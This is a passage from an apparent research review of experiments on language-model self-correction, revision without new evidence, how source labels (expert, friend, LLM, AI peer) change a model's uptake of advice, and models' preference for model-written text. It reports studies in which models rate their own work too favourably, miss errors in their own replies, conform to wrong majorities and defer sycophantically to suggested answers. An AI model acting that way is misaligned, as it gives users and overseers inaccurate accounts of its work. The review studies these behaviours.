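Tsui took questions paired with a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1" and "3", and varied where the wrong answer stood. In one version it was part of the user's message, and the model wrote a reply. In the other it formed the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. The self-correction blind spot is the proportion of correct outcomes lost by moving the error from the user's message to the model's reply:

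blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means that a model corrects errors in its own reply as often as errors in a user's message, and 1 means that it never corrects errors in its own reply. Across 14 open-weight models that do not reason before answering, the average was 0.645, so these models were much more likely to correct a user's error than their own.

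The rate varies a lot by model. The table shows selected results, including those for two closed models that Tsui tested separately on 448 maths problems, using real errors from solutions written by language models.

| Model | Correct, error in user's message | Correct, error in model's reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.9% | 24.6% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34% |
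| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2% | 15.4% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 38.2% | 8.0% | 79% |
| Phi-4 | 71.4% | 9.2% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1% | 2.0% | 89% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 49.6% | 1.6% | 97% |

A model can have a low blind spot and still be poor at correcting errors. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest blind spot here partly because it did poorly in both positions.

Tsui attributes most of the effect to training data. Models learn to answer questions from examples of good answers, which rarely contain a mistake followed by "wait, that's wrong". In five widely used collections of such examples, the typical answer contained no words signalling a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Consistent with this explanation, reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B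 on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, its blind spot shrank by 76%, even though very few of the examples were about maths.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error was an even simpler remedy, and it reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. On school maths problems, average accuracy after an error in the model's own reply rose from 18.3% to 79.6%. The models could evidently fix most of these errors but didn't do so without the added word.

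Part of the cause is also visible inside the models. Tsui compared the internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) when the same error appeared in the user's message and in the model's reply. The average difference was similar across datasets. Subtracting it while Llama 3.1 8B processed an error in its own reply raised its accuracy on the school maths problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. Accuracy was 65.2% when the error was in the user's message, so this difference explains a good part of the gap but not all of it. Adding "Wait" barely changed the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

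The two versions of the test differ in where the error appears as well as whose it is. When "The answer is 3" appears in the model's own reply, the model may end the reply there because the sentence looks finished. A user's message always calls for a new reply, which gives the model a chance to check. Some of the blind spot may therefore come from models stopping too early rather than from attachment to their own answers. This would also explain why adding "But" or "However" helped nearly as much as "Wait" on the simplest questions. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote a statement from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

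Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, many of them trivial, so it also doesn't estimate how often models miss errors that they would catch in someone else's work. In a separate test, Tsui took mistakes that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made themselves and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Most real mistakes went uncorrected whether they were in the model's own answer or in the user's message, presumably because a model that gets a problem wrong often lacks the knowledge to get it right.

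### Review in a fresh session

If a model misses errors because they appear in its own reply, a developer could paste the work into a new conversation and have the model review it there. Song (2026) tried this in *Cross-Context Review*, using Claude Opus 4.6 and 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real.

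A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fresh session found slightly fewer of the errors (27.1% against 28.3%) but raised fewer false alarms. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, clearly worse than the fresh session. A fresh reviewer given the original instructions along with the work scored 23.8%, so the extra context did not seem to help.

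In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song withdrew that claim after finding that one set of records might not be unedited model output and that the fresh session had come first in only one of the three runs. The remaining, narrower claim is that a second review is better run in a session that doesn't already contain the first.

This may be a poor test, because the errors were planted and Claude had not made them itself. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that ten frontier models often rated the same code or action more favourably when it appeared in their own turn. The effect was strongest for work the model had just produced, and much weaker or absent when work by people or other models was placed in its turn. A fresh session might therefore help more with a model's own mistakes than with planted ones.

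A model that rates its own work too highly may still accept corrections to it. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or including a certain word. The program picked out drafts that broke an instruction and confirmed that a small edit would fix each one. The model that wrote the draft then chose whether to accept the edit in the same conversation, and a model from a different family chose whether to accept it in a new conversation.

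Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of valid fixes to drafts they had written, while models new to the drafts rejected 20.4%. Self-preference would produce the opposite gap, and this one is small enough to be chance. When models rejected a fix to their own draft, they nearly always cited a flaw in the edit, and only one of 39 rejections expressed a preference for the original.

The wide variation among newcomers weakens the comparison. Authors in all four model families rejected between 14% and 18% of fixes, while the rate for newcomers ranged from 9% to 44%, depending on which models were judging. The gap might have been different if the newcomer had been another copy of the author. Guey and Bougault also caution that they cannot rule out effects smaller than about 13 points, and they tested only mid-tier models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

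Still, the result fits reasonably well with the others. An edit is a specific objection from outside, which a model left to rate its own work doesn't receive. The latitude experiment suggests that such objections have a strong effect even when a model can see its own answer.

### Does revising without new evidence help?

Many applications ask a model to reconsider its answer without giving it any new information. To find out whether this achieves anything, researchers need to compare it with simply asking the question again. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, ran both versions ten times with each of five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

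On a multiple-choice maths task, four of the five models did no better or worse when revising than when starting over, and Claude's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 80.9%. On questions about the order of events, the only clear difference was a gain for Claude, from 53.0% to 54.8%. When guessing the star rating that went with a film review, all five models did worse when revising, with average squared error rising by 8% to 29%.

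The wording of the request explains some of the loss of accuracy. The prompt attributed the earlier answer to "another annotator", even when it was the model's own, and asked the model to agree or disagree. These results therefore show how models revise an answer that they do not know is theirs. This matters because crediting an answer to another model removed choice-supportive bias in the latitude experiment. When Tao and colleagues told models to revise a film rating only if they could identify a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and lost less accuracy, though they still lost some.

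The prompt described the models' own answers and other models' answers in the same way, so a label cannot explain why the models revised other models' answers more often. A model is likely to agree with its own earlier answer because it would reach the same conclusion again, which is one reason experiments on attachment to an answer need a condition with the answer hidden.

People given the same tasks improved. Their average accuracy on the maths task rose from 83% to 88%, and their squared error on film ratings fell by 18%. But their first ratings had larger errors than any model's, which left more room to improve. They also could not start over without remembering their first answers, so the comparison cannot show that they gained from revising rather than from a second attempt.

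Tao and colleagues argue that revision without outside information cannot reduce a model's uncertainty about the right answer. The first answer came from the question, so it contains no information about the truth that the question didn't. That is correct, but a second attempt can still be useful. The model may not have extracted everything from the question the first time, and further work can find more, as when someone checks a long sum.

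Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found that revision produced both large gains and frequent losses in accuracy. The study covers 29 open-weight models on yes/no reading questions, school maths problems and questions about whether a correlation implies a cause. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The results were worst on the reading questions, where accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models. The setups varied between models, so differences between models are hard to interpret.

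The effect of revision on accuracy depends as much on how good the first answers are as on how good the revisions are. Llama 3.1 8B on the maths problems and Llama 3.1 70B on the reading questions each corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with only 5.4% for the 70B model, yet its accuracy rose by 25.5 points while the 70B model's fell by 1.1. The 8B model had only 17.4% of its answers right to begin with, so it had many errors to fix and few right answers to lose, whereas the 70B model began with 89.3% right. A starting score as low as 17.4% on school maths suggests that something about the setup was holding back the 8B model's first attempts, in which case much of its gain may just come from a second try under better conditions.

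In general, revision raises accuracy only if:

beneficial revision rate / harmful revision rate > first-pass accuracy / (1 − first-pass accuracy)

For a model that is right 89.3% of the time, the beneficial rate has to be more than 8.3 times the harmful rate, but the 70B model's was only about 6.4 times. At 95% accuracy, the ratio has to exceed 19.

Zhang tried five ways of asking 11 models to revise the same first answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to switch increased changes from right to wrong more than changes from wrong to right.

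Models often fail to correct an answer even when they are told it is wrong. On the maths task, the five models tested by Tao and colleagues could already partly tell their right answers from their wrong ones, as they revised wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. The researchers then told each model whether its first answer was correct, without revealing the solution. The models kept at least 97% of their right answers, but they fixed between about 17% (Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large) and 41% (DeepSeek-R1) of their wrong ones. Guessing among the other three options would have fixed 33%. For the weaker models, the feedback helped mainly by stopping them from changing right answers.

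## How labelling advice as human or AI changes its influence

In the latitude experiment, Gemma gave an answer extra weight when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own, but almost no extra weight when the prompt credited it to another model. Experimenters can compare human and AI labels in the same way, by keeping the advice fixed and changing only its stated source. A model shows source-dependent discounting if it gives identical advice different weight depending on the label.

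Two experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In February's, models followed advice labelled as coming from human experts far more than advice labelled as coming from other language models. In September's, they followed advice labelled as coming from AI peers more than advice labelled as coming from human peers. The labels also differed in ways other than whether the source was human, which probably explains much of the conflict.

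### Experts, friends and other models

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 300 yes/no questions from each of three datasets: BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (questions that take several steps of reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgments about short scenarios). Each model first answered without advice. A separate prompt then repeated the question and added a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". Other versions attributed the answer to friends or to other LLMs, and the group had one, three, five or nine members.

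The group was always unanimous, and it was right on a random half of the questions. On a yes/no question, such advice is no better than chance, though the models could not have detected this. The second prompt didn't contain the model's first answer, so a tendency to stick to an earlier answer can't have affected the results.

| Dataset | Wrong with no advice (range across models) | Wrong after nine LLMs gave the wrong answer | Wrong after nine experts gave the wrong answer |
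|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| StrategyQA | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| ETHICS | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Friends had about the same influence as LLMs, within two percentage points on every dataset. The first column matters because a model that gives the same wrong answer as its advisers on a yes/no question may have been wrong already. On BoolQ, nine wrong LLMs raised the error rate by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 25 for nine wrong experts.

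Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far nine wrong advisors moved Llama's log-odds on BoolQ toward the wrong answer. The shift was 7.97 for advisors labelled as experts, 3.70 for LLMs and 2.31 for friends. LLMs clearly had more influence than friends here, a difference that did not appear in the answers pooled across models.

In a second experiment, the prompt told models that one human and one LLM had given opposite answers. The models' answers differed from those they gave without advice in only 4% to 13% of trials. When the human was an expert, 91% of the changed answers on BoolQ matched the expert's answer, as did 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS. When the human was a friend, the figures were 40%, 38% and 28%, so the changed answers matched the LLM's more often than the friend's.

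The preference for the LLM over a friend is less well supported than the preference for the expert. On BoolQ, it rests on about 98 changed answers from four models. The published prompt also puts the human's answer before the LLM's, and Bajaj and Tiganj do not report swapping the order. A tendency to follow the last answer could therefore explain part of the preference for the LLM over a friend, but not the preference for experts, whose answers came first.

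The main problem is that no condition included an expert AI. "A domain expert" differs from "an LLM" both in knowing the subject well and in (presumably) being human, so the experiment can't show which difference led to the extra weight. Advice from a friend, the closest condition to a human without special expertise, got no more weight than advice from an LLM. That suggests expertise was the reason, but it doesn't rule out a preference for humans. A model might treat a friend as less knowledgeable than an LLM but give the friend's advice enough extra weight for being human to offset the difference.

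### Peers labelled as AI or human

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, compared AI and human peers without calling either experts. They tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included school science, logic puzzles and a text version of the line-matching test that Solomon Asch used in the 1950s to study conformity in people.

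Each model first answered questions alone, and only those it got right were used in the next stage. A new prompt then showed the model seven participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The prompt described the model as an AI assistant in a group study and included the sentence "Some participants are AI assistants like you; others are human participants." A tag after each participant's name labelled them as AI or human.

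Models adopted the wrong answer 17.4% of the time when all seven peers were AI assistants and 11.8% when all seven were human. This gap of 5.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 7.8) is unlikely to be due to chance. With no tags and no statement about groups, the rate was 13.3%. The AI label raised conformity significantly above that baseline, but the drop with the human label could be due to chance. A model may already assume that "Participant 1" in a study is a person, in which case the human tag would add little.

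Soffer and colleagues ran the same test with two other pairs of groups. In one, the prompt identified the model by its family (as a Llama model, for example), and the peers were either models from that family or GPT models. In the other, the prompt assigned the model to Group Blue and the peers to Blue or Green, without explaining what the colours meant.

| Groups named in the prompt | Conformity to own group | Conformity to other group | Gap | Gap when the model reasoned first |
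|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI / human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Own model family / GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Blue / Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |

The gap was largest between the two meaningless colour labels and smallest between humans and AIs. Models were about as willing to follow AI peers as Blue peers, but they followed humans nearly three times as often as Green peers. Swapping the colours made no difference.

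Asking the models to reason before answering cut conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also shrank the human–AI gap enough that it could be due to chance. Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning removes most of the group effects. This holds when they compare each group with the unlabelled baseline, but the gaps for colours and model families are still statistically significant when they compare the two groups directly.

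In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the language models, an unlabelled ally among the seven peers made no detectable difference on average. A human ally among six wrong AI peers seemed to raise conformity, from 17.4% to 20.0%, while an AI ally left it about the same, at 16.9%.

The rise in conformity caused by the human ally is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the analysis makes dozens of comparisons without correcting for them. But a lone outsider raised conformity more, and with stronger statistical evidence, when the groups were labelled by colour (from 16.4% to 22.5%) or by model family. This may be because identical tags are easy to ignore, while a single different one draws attention to the groups. When models reasoned first, a human ally reduced conformity to the AI majority, from 8.1% to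 6.9%.

In a further experiment, the tags described peers as safety-aligned or unaligned, or as safety-audited or unaudited. The prompt told the model that it had the safety credential itself, told it that it lacked the credential, or left its status out. Averaged over the two wordings, the results were:

| What the prompt said about the model | Conformity to peers with the credential | Conformity to peers without it | Gap |
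|---|---|---|---|
| It has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% | 20.6 points |
| Nothing | 19.6% | 6.2% | 13.4 points |
| It lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% | 7.1 points |

Being safety-aligned has little to do with knowing a science fact, so models seem to treat the credential as a general sign of reliability. Even models described as lacking the credential followed peers who had it more than peers who didn't. Group membership still mattered, since stating the model's own status increased or reduced this difference by about 7 points.

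### Ratings of texts credited to people or models

An earlier experiment, reported in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), measured how much models agree with a text when the prompt says who wrote it. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large wrote all 4,800 short statements, which covered 24 contested topics, including mask-wearing and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt described the author differently each time, for example as "a person" or an unspecified LLM, and one version gave no author.

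Compared with naming no author, crediting a statement to an LLM lowered average agreement by 0.85 percentage points in Mistral, 0.53 in DeepSeek and 0.34 in Grok. Crediting it to a person also lowered agreement slightly in these three models, so the human and LLM labels differed by even less. In o3-mini, both labels raised agreement, by 0.67 points for a person and 0.60 for an LLM.

The University of Zurich's announcement of the results, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* (2025), reports that the models trusted humans more than other LLMs and quotes Spitale as seeing "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content". That is a strong description of a difference of less than one point in a hundred. With thousands of statements per label, even a tiny difference will be statistically significant.

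The same experiment found large effects for other labels. Crediting statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty 0.85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle. Such a rating seems to depend more on whether the text fits the supposed author than on how reliable the author is. These results also show that the method can detect a strong label effect, but the human–AI distinction didn't produce one.

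A change in ratings may not lead to a change in answers. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) found that 40 model versions rated an answer 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt credited it to the model itself instead of another model. But when they asked 34 of the versions to correct wrong answers, the models fixed every one under both labels, so the test could not have detected a small effect on correction. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) also measures models' stated trust separately from their choices.

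### Advice from ChatGPT

Users often pass on advice second-hand, by mentioning what someone else thinks. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 21 ways for a user to word a suggested answer, some of them second-hand. It used about 42,000 short-answer factual questions and 14 open-weight models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to newer ones such as Gemma 4 31B. Each prompt suggested either the right answer or a plausible wrong one, and the model had to reply with a word or phrase, without reasoning.

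Five versions credited the suggestion to an outside source: a friend, a friend who is an expert, an expert in the area, an article or ChatGPT. Crediting it to ChatGPT raised accuracy the least of the five when the suggestion was right, but also lowered accuracy less when it was wrong. A wrong suggestion credited to an expert in the area lowered accuracy the most of the five, by 16 points from the models' average of 57% without any suggestion. The source made the most difference when the suggestion was right and the questions were hardest.

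Seo and colleagues suggest that models are more sceptical of other AIs, but the AI label they used, "ChatGPT", names a particular product. None of the 14 models tested comes from OpenAI, and much of the text they learned from probably describes older and less accurate versions of ChatGPT. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, peers labelled as GPT models had less influence (6.9%) than human ones (11.8%), while peers labelled as AI assistants had more (17.4%). The prompts described the groups differently, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a model's response to "ChatGPT" is a poor guide to how it would treat an unnamed AI system.

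### The designs compared

| Experiment | Human source | AI source | Does the prompt put the model in a group with the AI source? | Advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bajaj and Tiganj, one kind of source | Experts or friends | LLMs | No | 1 to 9 advisors, right half the time | Experts far ahead of LLMs; friends level with LLMs |
| Bajaj and Tiganj, two sources in conflict | An expert or a friend | An LLM | No | One of each, giving opposite answers | Expert ahead of LLM; LLM ahead of friend |
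| Soffer and colleagues | Human participants | AI assistants | Yes | 7 peers, all wrong | AI ahead by 5.6 points |
| Germani and Spitale | A person | An LLM | No | A written statement to rate | Human ahead by less than 1 point |
| Seo and colleagues | A friend or an expert | ChatGPT | No | One suggestion, right or wrong | Humans ahead of ChatGPT |

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain why their rankings disagree. The results do not imply that the models consistently prefer humans or AI.

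### Expertise

Models may use a label mainly as a clue to how often the source is right. This would explain the large effect of experts in the February experiment, and other work supports the idea. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that an endorsement has more influence when the prompt gives the endorser more expertise. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), an expert label made GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reverse their decisions 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often, even when the accompanying argument was identical.

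The same paper compared the expert with an assistant "queried in a separate session earlier today". The expert label led to 3.0 points more reversals in GPT-4o mini and 3.6 points more in GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model. But this comparison has the same flaw as the February one, since the expert is presumably a person and the assistant an AI system.

Expertise could also explain the September result, even though the prompt didn't mention expertise. Many of the questions were about science or logic, and a model could reasonably expect an AI assistant to answer them better than a random study participant. If models rank human experts above AI systems and AI systems above ordinary people, they would follow human experts over LLMs in one experiment and AI assistants over human participants in the other. This ranking also fits the trials in which a friend and an LLM disagreed.

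Two results count against perceived competence as the whole explanation. Models in Group Blue heavily discounted advice from Greens, although a group's colour is no evidence of competence. Correct answers labelled as coming from ChatGPT also had less influence than those labelled as coming from a friend, though this may be because of the name "ChatGPT".

On questions of taste, models seem to prefer humans even when a label signals competence. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave 13 models pairs of passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. The models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels, and 64.1% when the labels were swapped so that GPT-4's passage was labelled as human. People showed the same bias, but swapping the labels changed their choices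 by 13.7 points, compared with 34.3 for the models.

Since naming Queneau could have added prestige, Haverals and Martin repeated the test with "an award-winning AI" against "a human". The models still favoured the human label to a similar degree. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing a distinguished AI with an ordinary person, but the result may not carry over to factual advice. A literary prize doesn't show that an AI is accurate, and the opinions about art that models learn from include the view that human authorship is part of what makes writing good.

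### Group membership

Of the four experiments, only the September one used a prompt saying that the model was an AI and that some of the other participants were like it. The colour experiment shows that such a statement is enough to create a large gap, even when the groups are meaningless. The 5.6-point advantage for AI peers may therefore come from this statement rather than from a general tendency to trust AI.

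The other results allow a rough estimate of the gap without that statement. Putting the model in a colour group created a gap of 12.2 points in favour of its own group. If sorting participants into AI and human has the same effect, something about the human label must offset about 6.6 of those points, leaving the gap of 5.6. The safety experiment suggests a smaller human advantage of about 1 point, because stating the model's own status there changed the gap by only 6 to 7 points.

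Both estimates assume that the effects of different prompts can be added together, which may be false, especially when some of the rates are close to zero. They suggest that, by default, human peers would have about as much influence as AI peers or slightly more, which would agree much better with the other three experiments. Soffer and colleagues could have tested this by keeping the human and AI tags and dropping the statement about groups, but they left out such a statement only in the safety experiment.

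Seo and colleagues found an even larger effect from wording that groups the model with the user. Of the 21 wordings, "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" lowered accuracy the most, by 29 points when X was wrong. However, the question is about what "we" think, which is already in the prompt, so a model that repeats X is arguably answering correctly.

### The number of advisors, wrong advice and newer models

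The number of advisors doesn't explain the opposite results, because experts had more influence than LLMs both in groups of nine and when one expert disagreed with one LLM. How the prompt presented the advisors may matter more. In the February experiment, the user says "I asked", which in effect vouches for the answers, while the September prompt lists what other participants said. Nobody has tested whether this difference changes the human–AI comparison.

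The use of wrong advice can't explain the conflict either, because experts had more influence than LLMs in the February experiment on the questions where the advice was wrong. For the September result, Soffer and colleagues used only questions that the model could answer alone and majorities that were always wrong, so any added influence did harm. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the AI label also makes models more willing to accept a good correction. The label may well do so, since the expert panel in Hu and Qu's experiment increased harmful and beneficial revisions by similar amounts.

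The age of the models is also an unlikely explanation, because the two experiments used similar ones, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Their age could still affect how well the results apply to current models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge comments that contained logical fallacies and were labelled as the work of a human, an AI or both together. The models' judgments stayed fairly stable across the labels, while the labels had more effect on the judgments of 505 human participants.

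Judging an argument is a different task from changing an answer, so newer models may still respond to labels when they receive advice, as GPT-5.6 Terra did. A better reason to expect a small human–AI gap in current models is that many of them reason before answering by default, and the gap nearly disappeared when the models Soffer and colleagues tested did so.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

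The missing comparison is between a human and an AI system with the same stated expertise. An experimenter could credit the same answer to a human expert, an AI system that performs at expert level, a person with no special knowledge of the subject or an AI system with none. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) already uses a subject expert, a student and another AI assistant as sources for the same multiple-choice questions, so adding these sources would be a modest extension. If only expertise matters, the expert AI should have as much influence as the human expert. If models favour humans as such, the human should have more influence at both levels of expertise.

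The experimenter could use the colours again to test whether models follow other AI systems because they are AI or because they are in the same group. In one version, the model and the human participants would be in Group Blue and the other AI systems in Group Green. In another, the model would share a group with the AI systems, and a third would have no groups. If models follow AI peers because they share a group, they should follow the humans instead in the first version. If they trust AI systems more in general, the AI systems should have more influence than the humans in all three.

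The advice should be right half the time, and the model should answer both with and without reasoning beforehand. The experiment also needs a control in which the assertion appears with no speaker. The experiment would have to be fairly large, because the remaining differences may be only a few percentage points. Reliably distinguishing a switch rate of 15% from one of 18% takes about 2,400 questions per label, or fewer if every label appears with the same questions.

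Even the label "expert" could suggest different accuracy for a human and an AI system. The prompt could therefore state that each source is right on, say, 80% of similar questions. If a model answering alone still gave one source more weight, expected accuracy could not justify the difference.

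## Whether models favour text written by models when no source is named

Real advice from a person and from a model differs in wording as well as in label, so a model could give one more weight than the other even if no source is named. Wording has an effect if changing the text changes the advice's influence while the stated source stays the same, and the label has an effect if changing the stated source does so while the text stays the same. Hiding the source would remove the label's effect but not the effect of wording.

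### Choosing between descriptions

The best-known evidence on wording comes from choices between descriptions, not from advice. For *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues collected 109 product listings from an online shop, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) then wrote their own versions, using a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human listing for each product, the rest of the paper for each abstract, and only the title and year for each film.

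Each model then saw a human's text and a model's text about the same item and had to recommend one of the two products, papers or films. The prompt left out who had written each text. Every pair appeared in both orders, because many models tend to pick whichever option comes first. For comparison, 13 research assistants also chose between the human texts and those written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with six assistants for each kind of item.

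| Writer of the model's text | Item | Models chose the model's text | People chose the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues define the bias as the amount by which models choose model-written text more often than people do. When GPT-4 wrote the text, the bias was 53 percentage points for products, 17 for papers and 12 for films.

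Sales language doesn't seem to explain the result for products. In an earlier version of the experiment, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (*AI AI Bias*, 2024) also generated descriptions with a prompt that left out the product's title and the instruction to make the description attractive to buyers. On average, eight models chose GPT-4's text 83.1% of the time with the original prompt and 82.8% with the plainer one, though the rate for GPT-3.5's text fell from 66.5% to 61.0%.

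### The dispute over quality and human judges

Yu (2025) objected in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the models might be responding to style rather than to AI authorship itself. Yu also suggested that the human texts might be less polished, in which case some of the preference would reflect real quality. Yu called for expert-written texts and a more diverse group of human judges.

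Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that experts typically write paper abstracts and product listings, and that they had included human judges to allow for differences in quality. They accepted that models may be reacting to style, but argued that this would still be an error, since a listing's style is not evidence that the product is good. They agreed that larger and more diverse human studies are needed.

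The reply is most convincing for products, where people mostly preferred the human text. It is less convincing for papers and films, where people also preferred GPT-4's versions. The remaining gaps of 12 and 17 points depend on six judges per dataset, and careless choices move a judge's result closer to 50% even if the underlying preference is the same.

The counting method may also widen the gap slightly. The 2024 version includes people's answers of no preference in the human total but excludes models' invalid answers. Excluding both would raise the human figure for GPT-4's abstracts in that version from 60% to 65%. If Laurito and colleagues calculated the 2025 figures the same way, those figures slightly overstate the bias.

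### A preference for one's own text or for any model's

A model that favours model-written text might favour its own writing in particular or the writing of models in general. A reanalysis from October 2026 used the same data to distinguish the two. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, took the 25 combinations of writer and chooser for each kind of item and modelled how often the chooser picked the model's text:

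share choosing the model's text = average + writer effect + chooser effect + own-model premium

The writer effect measures how attractive a model's text is to every chooser, and the chooser effect measures how much a given model leans toward model-written text in general. The premium applies only when writer and chooser are the same model, and it equals the average of those five combinations minus the average of the other 20.

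| Item | Model judging its own text | Model judging another model's text | Own-model premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | 1.3 points |
| Papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 points |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | 5.4 points |

The pooled premium is 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To check whether this could be chance, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of assigning an "own" chooser to each writer, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large. The study would have detected a true premium of 5 points 97% of the time, so a large premium is unlikely, but one of 2 or 3 points remains possible. The preference for model-written text in general was far stronger. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time.

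Position bias can make a model appear to disfavour its own writing. Llama chose its own product descriptions 19.5 points less often than other models' descriptions, but 1.9 points more often among pairs where it made the same choice in both orders. Position decided its choice in 72% of the pairs containing its own text, compared with 26% of the others.

Żatuchin discloses a commercial interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the calculations use the original public data. A bigger limitation is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier. Averaging over several models can also hide opposing preferences.

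Newer models do show such differences. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 90 texts written by models from the same three companies. After adjusting for the quality of each model's writing and how high each judge tended to score, GPT scored unlabelled text from its own family 0.34 points higher on a ten-point scale and Gemini 0.55 points higher, while Claude scored its own family's text 0.28 points lower.

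*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang) found that models choosing between résumés preferred the ones they had written over those written by humans or other models, even after controlling for the quality of the content. The evidence that models generally prefer model-written text is fairly consistent, but whether a model prefers its own text seems to depend on the model and the task.

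### What might cause the preference

One possible reason models favour model-written text is that it tends to be smooth and orderly, and a model judging it may take those features as signs of quality. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that models preferred model-written summaries to human ones, including summaries by smaller models. The preference was stronger when the two summaries had less wording in common, which suggests that models share some stylistic feature.

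An experimenter can test this by having one model rewrite both texts in the same style. According to Żatuchin, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), doing so with pairs of answers reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. The same test could compare human and model texts. But rewriting may also repair unclear human prose, so a smaller preference afterwards would not prove that the change in style alone had reduced it.

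Length is easier to control, since experimenters could write each text at several lengths and check whether the preference remains when the lengths match. Without a word limit, the models' abstracts were two to three times as long as the human ones, so Laurito and colleagues asked the models for similar lengths. They report doing this only for abstracts, and length may explain part of the much larger preference for model-written product descriptions. Length could also matter in real advice. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), models' persuasive messages were much longer than humans' and had more elaborate explanations.

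A third possibility is that models favour text they find predictable. The usual measure is perplexity, which comes from the probabilities that a model assigns to a text's tokens:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

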